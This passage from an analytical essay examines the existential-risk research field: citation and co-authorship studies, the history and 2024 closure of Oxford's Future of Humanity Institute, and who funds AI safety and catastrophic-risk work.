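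Baum, who wrote more of the Foundations cluster than anyone else, does not fit the techno-utopian description well. Jehn and colleagues summarise him as arguing that most measures against global catastrophes are worthwhile for the sake of the near future alone, and that only some depend on caring about the distant future. The cluster also includes papers criticising the field's methods for estimating probabilities, and a paper arguing for several definitions of existential risk instead of a single one.

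Still, the number of papers someone writes is a weak measure of their power. A single definition that everyone adopts might shape a field's priorities more than twenty papers on emergency food.

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially, but very few authors came from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. We can infer little about Oxford from the 60% figure, since it covers every university and think tank in both countries. OpenAlex mostly records universities and not the institutes within them, so it could not show how much of the literature came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Jehn and colleagues named that institute as one of four key organisations, along with ALLFED, CSER and Baum's institute, based on the affiliations of the most prolific authors.

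About 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific are women. The review estimated gender from first names, which is crude but probably good enough for a gap this large. Men make up around 85% of the authors in the food security cluster, while pandemics and biotechnology are the closest to even. These figures support Cremer and Kemp's view that the field is unrepresentative, but they are weak evidence that a few philosophers made it so. The food security cluster, which has the largest gap, is mostly about practical matters such as growing food without sunlight, and Jehn and colleagues point out that several of the disciplines the field draws on were already mostly male.

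The range of topics has widened. The Foundations and Governance clusters dominated from 2000 to 2010, then research spread more evenly. The food security cluster began in 2015, and papers on pandemics increased in 2020 even as the field's total output fell. This fits Beard and Torres's account of a diversifying field, although newer clusters can still inherit older assumptions. Most of the newer clusters link back to the Foundations cluster, probably by citing its definitions.

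AI accounts for about a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and it comes up in nearly all the other clusters too. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and ecological collapse gets surprisingly little attention. This is partly because large groups of researchers were already studying these dangers under other names.

Jehn and colleagues link the focus on AI to the field's history. Another of their referees thought this misleading, because Bostrom's 2002 article has only one paragraph on AI and *Global Catastrophic Risks* only one chapter focused on it. The referee thought the focus came later, as researchers studied the subject more. In the published review, Jehn and colleagues accept that the 2002 article mentions AI only in passing, but maintain that much of the early work gave it major attention.

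If the referee is right, Bostrom's first definition did not by itself put AI at the top of the list. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* could still have helped to do so, but funding and the progress of AI itself are also possible explanations.

### Who gets cited

The same referee considered influence more relevant than output. The published review uses citations and OpenAlex's relevance score as rough measures of influence. The most prominent works are Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and Ord's *The Precipice*, though *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these three. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field's most influential researchers are Bostrom, Ord and Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer who co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

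The citation pattern is the review's best evidence for the critics' case. Two of the three most influential researchers were Oxford philosophers, though neither was among the few most prolific authors. People outside Oxford wrote much of the literature, but they kept citing a few works from Oxford.

The ranking is partly circular, however, because Bostrom's article and the 2008 book brought the two search terms into use. Searching for those terms tends to find people who adopted them, and they tend to cite the people who coined them. OpenAlex's relevance score adds to the problem because it depends partly on how well a document matches the search.

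The search missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed after a nuclear war, because the paper uses neither search term. It also missed most research on nuclear winter and a large literature on extreme climate change. Including this work would make Bostrom and Ord look less central to the study of global disasters, but not necessarily to the community that calls its subject existential risk.

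The search could also understate the influence of the field's founders. Much technical work on AI risk appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may well influence the people who write there more than they influence the average academic author.

A citation also does not mean agreement. Critics of Bostrom's definition have to cite it, so *Democratising Risk* adds to the apparent influence of the papers it criticises. Other authors cite the definition in an opening sentence and then write about crops or viruses without using it again. To find out how many researchers accept Bostrom's view of the future, someone would have to read the citing papers or ask their authors.

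Cremer and Kemp had made their own small comparison in May 2021, using Google Scholar. They found 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 articles together, and 24 for a rival framework, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018). That paper argues that researchers pay too much attention to sudden events that could kill everyone at once, and too little to society's vulnerabilities and slower paths to disaster.

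Bostrom's two articles had almost 44 times as many citations as the one by Liu and colleagues. Cremer and Kemp themselves called this comparison imperfect, and it exaggerates the gap because Bostrom's articles had been out for about nineteen and eight years and the other for only three. Bostrom's articles averaged roughly 38 citations each per year, against eight for the article by Liu and colleagues, a ratio of about five to one. This is still only a rough comparison, since the field was much larger in 2018 than in 2002, which helped newer papers. A fairer test would count only citations made after both frameworks were available.

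The rival framework did not redefine existential risk, so a researcher could follow it completely and still cite Bostrom for the definition. The citation counts therefore do not measure how many researchers preferred one work to the other.

More recent figures don't settle the matter because they come from different indexes:

- Academic Influence's *Nick Bostrom*, an undated profile, lists 351 citations for the 2002 article.
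- A University of Copenhagen page for Liu and colleagues, also undated, gives 16 from Scopus, an index that usually produces lower counts than Google Scholar.
- Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, which uses OpenAlex data, gives about 3,100 citations for 47 papers, many of them on space or human enhancement.

None of these is comparable with the 2021 count. The rival framework has had some recognition beyond citation counts, since Beard and Hobson's 2024 anthology reprinted work by Liu and colleagues.

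Counts like these can hardly test the more serious accusation that people discouraged dissent, because abandoned papers don't appear in catalogues or get cited.

### Do AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together?

Co-authorship is another sign of how closed a research community is. AI safety researchers try to keep advanced systems under control and prevent catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Some of the harshest critics of longtermism, including Gebru, come from AI ethics.

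Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both lists. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

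Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels or rearranged the links at random. But the division is less clean than this suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both lists.

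Their other main finding is that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting them. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels on the same network, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the effect comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, whatever they work on.

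The distances between authors are also hard to interpret. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, which suggests a real separation. But the figure was 23.6% for pairs within AI safety and only 15% for pairs within AI ethics. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers, perhaps because they come from many disciplines.

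These results also depend on what counts as safety. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared them with a separate classification of papers from many of the same conferences. The two studies agreed closely on which papers counted as ethics, but Silva defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller had also included work on making ordinary systems robust and explaining their decisions.

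Even with the narrower definition, Silva found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Silva argues that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Yet few of the papers dealt directly with the catastrophes that worry existential-risk scholars. Only 28 were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or controlling AI systems that might resist. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended.

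It is hard to tell from this how much the field's founders shaped AI safety. Roytburg and Miller trace its origins to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose best-known works are books and online essays. A study of recent conference papers leaves these out. A researcher who studies the inside of a language model could write the same abstract whether they chose the subject after reading *Superintelligence* or because it was an interesting problem with good job prospects.

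## The Oxford institutes and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Counts of papers leave out most of what a research institute does, which can include hiring people, training students, inviting visitors and briefing ministers. Between 2005 and 2025, Oxford had several bodies that did this work for existential risk or effective altruism. A handful of people founded them, but the oldest and best known had little power within the university.

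### Seven bodies and their founders

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began as a three-year project. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of this paid for Bostrom and three researchers. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) writes that it grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience, was one of the first researchers and stayed until it closed. He warns that his insider's account is neither unbiased nor complete.

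The effective altruist charities came a few years later. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) describes how Ord and MacAskill, then a graduate student, met in a graveyard in 2009 and talked for five hours about giving. They later founded Giving What We Can. In 2011 MacAskill helped start 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism combined the two projects in one charity that same year.

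| Body | Founders and date | Legal tie to the university | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom, 2005 | Part of the Faculty of Philosophy | Four people at first, about 40 at its peak |
| Giving What We Can | Ord and MacAskill, 2009 | None | Several thousand members |
| 80,000 Hours | MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, 2011 | None | A few dozen staff by the early 2020s |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | MacAskill, Ord and colleagues, 2011 | None | A few dozen staff by the early 2020s |
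| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Allan Dafoe, 2017 | Part of FHI until 2021, then none | FHI's largest team before it left |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Hilary Greaves as founding director, 2018 | University research institute | About two dozen staff authors over seven years |
| Forethought | MacAskill and colleagues, late 2010s | None | A small team |

Two successive organizations have used the name Forethought. The first awarded fellowships to academics who studied how to do the most good, and the second studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

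Between them, Ord and MacAskill founded or worked for six of these seven bodies, and the seventh, GovAI, developed within FHI. The concentration that critics describe is clearer in these ties than in the publication counts, but it is also roughly what we would expect when two friends start a movement in the town where they work.

The line between university and charity was often blurred. The 80,000 Hours website claimed an affiliation with both FHI and GPI until February 2023, as a forum user pointed out in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*. Open Philanthropy supported GPI partly through the university and partly through Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours. From 2021 FHI, GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared an office building, Trajan House, with a lunch room intended to get people from different organisations to mingle. University rules barred FHI staff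 from using the building's nap room.

The ties extended to Cambridge as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration, became the founding executive director of CSER.

### What an institute can do that an author cannot

FHI set out to build new fields of research. Sandberg explains that this meant persuading other researchers that a topic deserved study, writing research agendas, setting up organisations and, if all went well, "helping to direct funding and interest to the field". FHI therefore openly aimed to set the agenda. Many ambitious institutes have the same aim, but FHI was unusually well equipped to achieve it.

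Control over jobs mattered most. Because Oxford hardly ever dismisses anyone, FHI hired researchers for two or three years and then offered an extension to about 30% of them. Sandberg says this let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates and favoured people who loved the work over "careerists". It also gave Bostrom, the director, a great deal of influence over who stayed in the field, and researchers nearing the end of a contract had an obvious reason not to annoy him. None of the former staff whom Sandberg and Ough quote accuse Bostrom of using this power to punish a critic.

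Some people at FHI disagreed with Bostrom. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of imagining advanced AI as an agent with goals of its own, and argued that a collection of AI services could provide most of the benefits without some of the risks. FHI published it, and Drexler stayed until the closure. Cremer was a research scholar at FHI and later told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps harmful.

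GPI also published work that challenged the case for existential-risk research. Its publications include several papers by one of its own philosophers, David Thorstad. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad considered a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends everything. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises that value by fv, whatever the level of risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of one century, which is tiny compared with the 10³² lives in the calculation that Cremer and Kemp criticised. Defenders can reply that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, in which case the future is worth far more.

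Thorstad's paper is good evidence that an Oxford institute would fund and promote an attack on one of the field's central arguments. But Thorstad uses expected value and mathematical models, as does the argument he attacks. Scholars who reject those methods may have found it harder to get a post, and a list of publications doesn't show how many of them applied.

Training was another way to shape the field. In 2018 FHI started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students whose work "aligned closely with FHI's core areas of focus". GPI ran a summer fellowship and an economics programme whose 14 listed alumni moved on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Choosing people partly by topic doesn't require them to hold any particular opinion, but two years among people who take an idea seriously will probably affect what a young researcher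 believes.

FHI's conferences brought academics together with people from outside the university. Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. In January 2011 Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded AI company DeepMind, spoke at the institute's first conference on AI, where participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

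Governments also listened to the institute's staff. Sandberg names eight who were invited to speak to the UK Parliament. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and several junior researchers worked in government on secondment. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. A bestselling author might receive some of these invitations without an institute, but a secondment usually requires an employer. This record supports Cremer and Kemp's reply to the claim that these scholars only write papers.

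Both institutes could also publish under Oxford's name without going through a journal, FHI in its technical reports and GPI in its working papers. For instance, GPI published Leopold Aschenbrenner's study of economic growth and existential risk as a working paper while he was an intern at FHI. In his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy for FHI's decline. The report is in Oxford's research archive, which lists his department as the Philosophy Faculty.

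Sandberg's history also helps date the field's focus on AI. In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because of a European Union grant. Its members already worried about AI, but the subject was not a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

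This fits the referee's comment to Jehn and colleagues that the focus on AI came later than Bostrom's 2002 article. It also means that FHI turned to AI several years before Open Philanthropy made its first major grant to the institute, in 2017. Open Philanthropy may have helped the work grow, but it cannot have caused the change of direction.

### The quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy

According to Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute's closing notice, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says negotiation occasionally eased it. Lead researchers and many junior staff left. GovAI became independent in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

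Nearly all the detail about the quarrel comes from FHI's side. Ough, a journalist, interviewed many former staff and clearly admired the institute, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website. Several former staff told Ough that relations grew worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment.

FHI's staff complained that the university was too slow. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took 308 emails. Staff jokingly made reading and writing that many emails a unit of work called "the Oxford". They also found it almost impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult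 to accept, and the expansion never happened.

The faculty's known complaints sound minor. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Ough adds in an earlier article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bill.

These irritations reflected a disagreement about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which made a philosophy faculty an odd home for it.

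Some of the most convincing evidence comes from FHI's friends, who partly blame the institute. Sandberg admits that it neglected university politics and made "serious missteps" in dealing with the rest of Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year.

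FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. A large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, then the biggest in the faculty's history, was never spent.

### The 1996 email and the 2023 apology

On 9 January 2023, Sandberg posted Bostrom's apology for an old email on Twitter. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, had told a transhumanist mailing list that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that claim. Torres had found the email, and Bostrom published the email himself when he learned it was about to come out. By his own account, he had first apologised within a day of sending it.

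In the new apology, Bostrom repudiated the email and called it disgusting. He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in ability, and said that whether genes also contribute was outside his expertise. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reported that other academics found some of these answers evasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible".

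The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom Oxford philosopher admits writing racist N-word email* quotes a statement in which Oxford confirmed that it and the faculty were investigating, and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". Ough reports that the university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

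### Why Oxford closed the institute

In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

Oxford has never explained the decision in public. Commenters in the discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, quote a statement in which the university called the decision "difficult", thanked the researchers and expected others at Oxford to continue their work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and had denied any link with the email.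 Oxford has not contradicted his account, but it is secondhand.

Some of the other explanations cannot account for the start of the decline, because the freeze began in 2020, before the events they cite. Cremer and Kemp published their critique in December 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022, and the email became public two months later. Any of these events might still have influenced the decision to let the contracts lapse.

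Several people have guessed at such influences. In *End of the Future of Humanity*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a long-standing critic of Bostrom, suggested that the Bankman-Fried scandal might have affected Oxford's attitude, but cited no document. One LessWrong commenter had heard gossip that the university disliked FHI's rapid hiring of junior staff, and another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story. FHI's staff also suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging a plan to move FHI to the Faculty of Physics. That may be true, but they had lost a long fight with the Faculty of Philosophy and were likely to suspect sabotage.

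Sandberg explains the closure by comparing Oxford to a coral reef with many nooks where odd fish can hide, and says FHI "grew too big for its hole". This fits the evidence better than the alternatives. The quarrel began well before the scandals. GPI, which worked on many of the same questions but published in conventional journals, survived in the same faculty for another year, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to be the main cause. The email probably made a rescue harder, because it took the director away for months when the institute most needed someone to negotiate for it.

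The official reason still looks incomplete. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy and promised "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. Ough assumes that the lab replaced FHI. Whether or not it did, the faculty was evidently willing to host a new centre, provided it had different staff.

### Where people went

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, less than sixteen months after FHI. GPI's closing notice gives no reason. The economist Eva Vivalt had succeeded Greaves as director. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that GPI under Greaves had built a community of philosophers and economists interested in its questions.

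Many of FHI's researchers stayed in the field. Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure, The Guardian reported, and told Ough he had had his "fill of academia". Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI, and Drexler continued to work on AI strategy.

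Ord first moved to the Oxford Martin School, another Oxford institution founded with James Martin's money. According to Ough, by 2025 Ord was also working at Forethought with MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher. Forethought has its office in Oxford but no tie to the university.

Others had left long before FHI closed. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety there, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ough counts dozens of former staff at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and a few became grantmakers.

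### Whether the closure counts against the critics

Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and then closed it, and the institute's richest donor could not prevent this. That seems odd if a few Oxford philosophers controlled an entrenched orthodoxy. The closure is strong evidence that the field's founders had little power over Oxford.

But the critics' main claim was about power over a field, and a group can dominate a small field while being unpopular in its own university. By 2020 FHI's ideas no longer depended on FHI. Its alumni worked in AI companies and governments, *The Precipice* had been published, and the effective altruist charities had never belonged to the university. GovAI left in 2021 and, in Sandberg's view, became a leading institution in its area. There is little sign that the freeze weakened the group's influence, as it should have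 if that influence had depended on the institute.

The dispersal did make the influence less concentrated in one respect. Bostrom no longer decides which researchers get another contract, and former colleagues now answer to many employers. Some of those employers, such as the AI companies, have interests that differ from the aims of the philosophers who started the field.

Leaving the university also removed some checks. In FHI's early years, outside members of the faculty sat on its appointment panels, and its researchers felt pressure to write papers that other academics could follow. FHI's staff found these demands stifling, and some were, but the demands gave people outside the movement a say in whom FHI hired and what it published. The Faculty of Philosophy has no such say over GovAI or Forethought, which depend much more on their funders.

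## Who paid for the research

Groups such as GovAI and Forethought no longer answer to a university faculty, so it matters who pays them. Grant records are the most direct way to test the charge that a few rich donors held most of the influence over the field. But the records are incomplete, because funders publish some grants late and others never. The largest private funder's share of a single year's funding ranges from a sixth to more than half, depending on what we count.

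### The money in December 2021

Cremer and Kemp put their evidence about funding in a footnote, which gives totals from Open Philanthropy's grants database as of 1 December 2021. By then Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Its grants included more than $14 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

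The footnote also names three donors who made their fortunes in technology: Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and CSER's co-founder, Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Musk, who also gave money to FHI and sat on CSER's advisory board. Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the institute.

These figures support the charge that funding was concentrated, but they fit the usual story about Oxford less well. FHI's $14 million equals about 4% of the $332 million in Open Philanthropy's three categories, and CSET, which mostly studies AI and national security, got almost four times as much as FHI. Cremer and Kemp warn that their list is incomplete and that not all of the AI money was for existential risk.

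The footnote leaves out the largest gift, cryptocurrency worth $665 million that Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions the gift but reasonably excludes it from its chart of annual funding, because the institute could not have spent so much in a year. The gift was more than three times what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risks by the end of 2021, so Buterin was the field's biggest donor at the time if donations are counted when they are made rather than when researchers receive the money.

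CSER's income is harder to trace. Tallinn was an early backer, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is not part of the effective altruism movement, paid for one of the centre's first large projects. Neither Cremer and Kemp's footnote nor the later databases break down CSER's funding in more detail. Kemp and Beard both worked there, so it would be useful to know whether the critics' own institute had a wider range of donors than FHI did.

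Existential risk was also a minority interest among effective altruist donors, though a donor can dominate a small field with a small part of a fortune. *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet that a forum user compiled in 2022, found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health.

### What the databases leave out

The most ambitious attempt to trace the funding is a dataset that a LessWrong user published in 2026. It lists 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, major papers and the founding of organisations. The user took them from funders' announcements, tax filings, government websites and community retrospectives, and gave each one a date, research area, source and confidence rating. The dataset mostly excludes work on nuclear war, pandemics and food security.

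According to the dataset, Open Philanthropy spent $1.19 million on technical AI safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017, and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The jump in 2017 came mostly from a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Without it, the 2017 total would have been about $13 million.

The dataset also lists 79 grants and programmes worth $764 million. Private donors provided $415 million, governments $339 million, and a fund run by AI companies the remaining $9 million. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that were right, the critics' account would be out of date.

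But the comparison mixes two kinds of figures. For governments, it counts the full budgets they announced, such as £100 million for a British taskforce, which they might spend over several years. For Open Philanthropy, it counts $177 million in individual grants, although the dataset's own annual totals for it add up to about $304 million. Even the higher figure is too low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The two-year total of $519 million is far more than the dataset attributes to all governments over the whole period.

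For 2024, the dataset has only $28 million from the same funder, a sixth of what the funder reports. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since field-building includes courses and scholarships, and some comes from grants that never reached the public database. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), another forum user's update of the earlier spreadsheet, thought the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

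Grant labels also cause mistakes. In 2022 a commenter on the original spreadsheet calculated that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Bankman-Fried founded, had given $20 million for AI that year, compared with $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy. The spreadsheet's compiler replied that the downloaded version of Open Philanthropy's database showed only one label for each grant, so an AI grant of more than $13 million had been listed under "longtermism". Including that grant brings Open Philanthropy's total to about $15 million and closes most of the gap.

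The LessWrong dataset also shows a shift towards technical safety, which rises to about 60% of events in 2024–2026. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes most of the philosophy, falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The philosophers did roughly as much as before, but a much larger technical field grew up around them. Excluding grants, the dataset contains nine events in the first period and 82 in the last, so work on foundations and strategy went from about six events to about five.

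The compiler warns that event counts reflect what someone recorded, not how much happened, and that recent years received far more attention than early ones. The compiler also calls any explanation of why the field changed an interpretation. These serious limits make the dataset more useful for dating particular grants than for measuring anyone's share.

### The largest private funder's share

We can start estimating that share for 2023 by looking at spending to reduce existential and similar risks from advanced AI. The overview of AI safety funding found that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn, spent $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total was 57%.

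The overview also estimates what others spent. Safety teams at four AI companies cost about $32 million, universities and the US National Science Foundation contributed $11 million, and individual donors gave around $2 million. Two funds that AI companies announced that year were worth $10 million each. Including all this spending reduces Open Philanthropy's share to 32%, or to 17% if the British taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million) is also added.

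The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers, with what they gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Some of its figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

| Year | What is counted | Total | Share of Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three main funds for risks from advanced AI | $80 million | 57% |
| 2023 | The same, plus companies, universities and other donors | $145 million | 32% |
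| 2023 | The same, plus the British taskforce | $270 million | 17% |
| 2025 | Grantmakers in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | $554 million | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | The same grantmakers | $1.8 billion | 56% |

Open Philanthropy was the largest private funder on every count, but in the third row the British government's taskforce accounted for more, about 46% of the total. Open Philanthropy's share probably did not rise as steeply between 2023 and 2025 as it does in the table. The 2023 figures come from the public database, which omits many of Open Philanthropy's grants, so its true share that year was probably higher than 57%.

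The bulletin does not cover what companies and governments spent on AI safety in 2025. If they together spent more than about $246 million, Coefficient Giving paid for less than half of all AI safety spending that year. That seems quite likely, given how large the AI companies have become and that the British institute alone has a budget of about £50 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's own estimate for 2024 implies a lower share. Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. The AI total would then be $450–750 million, and the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed would be 22–37% of it. The real share was probably higher, because the $168 million seems to exclude its grants for AI policy. The article acknowledges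 that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

The right total to use depends on whose work funders might be influencing. Researchers at small non-profits can't draw on Google DeepMind's payroll, so the philanthropic total is the relevant one for them, and a single funder provides most of it. For the direction of AI safety as a whole, the wider total, which includes company spending, is fairer, and no private donor provides a majority of that money.

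Neither count covers existential-risk studies in the narrow sense, meaning institutes such as CSER, ALLFED and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and none of these databases gives a total for them. Their finances seem to have worsened while money for AI safety was growing. A commenter on the 2025 update wrote that ALLFED had been forced to "massively downsize" and that CSER and Baum's institute had also shrunk. The update found that funding for areas other than AI had stayed about the same, but its breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, and the non-AI categories were mostly biology and pandemics. The commenter asked where the money was going, if not to the best-known institutes.

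Institutes that study several kinds of catastrophe together were declining while AI, the donors' favourite risk, attracted hundreds of millions of dollars. This is some of the better evidence for the critics in the grant records. But AI was also advancing very quickly, and a donor with no interest in anyone's philosophy might have made the same choice.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the Future Fund, rather than Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder of work on the long-term future. Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the fund in late February, and Beckstead and MacAskill were among the people involved. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

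By the end of June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). The largest categories were effective altruism itself, with $34 million, and biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, with $30 million. AI received $20 million. Using these figures, a commenter on the 2022 spreadsheet estimated that longtermist causes had so far received $97 million from FTX that year and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. FTX's share would then be about 70% of the combined total, though this may be too high because Open Philanthropy was slow to publish its grants.

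The Future Fund tried to spread decisions among more people. It gave over 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising, and it usually approved or rejected their choices within 72 hours. Its open call attracted more than 1,700 applications.

| Route | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million |
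| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million |

Regrantors made most of the grants, but the fund's staff allocated more than half of the money, in only 25 decisions. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The fund had also chosen them partly because they shared its values, so having more decision-makers did not necessarily widen the range of views. However, one regrant funded $100,000 in prizes for essays criticising effective altruism.

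The fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The LessWrong dataset wrongly lists this as the sum pledged at the fund's launch and compares it with $18.7 million "actually disbursed". The smaller figure covers only named grants for AI safety, so the comparison greatly understates how much the fund paid out.

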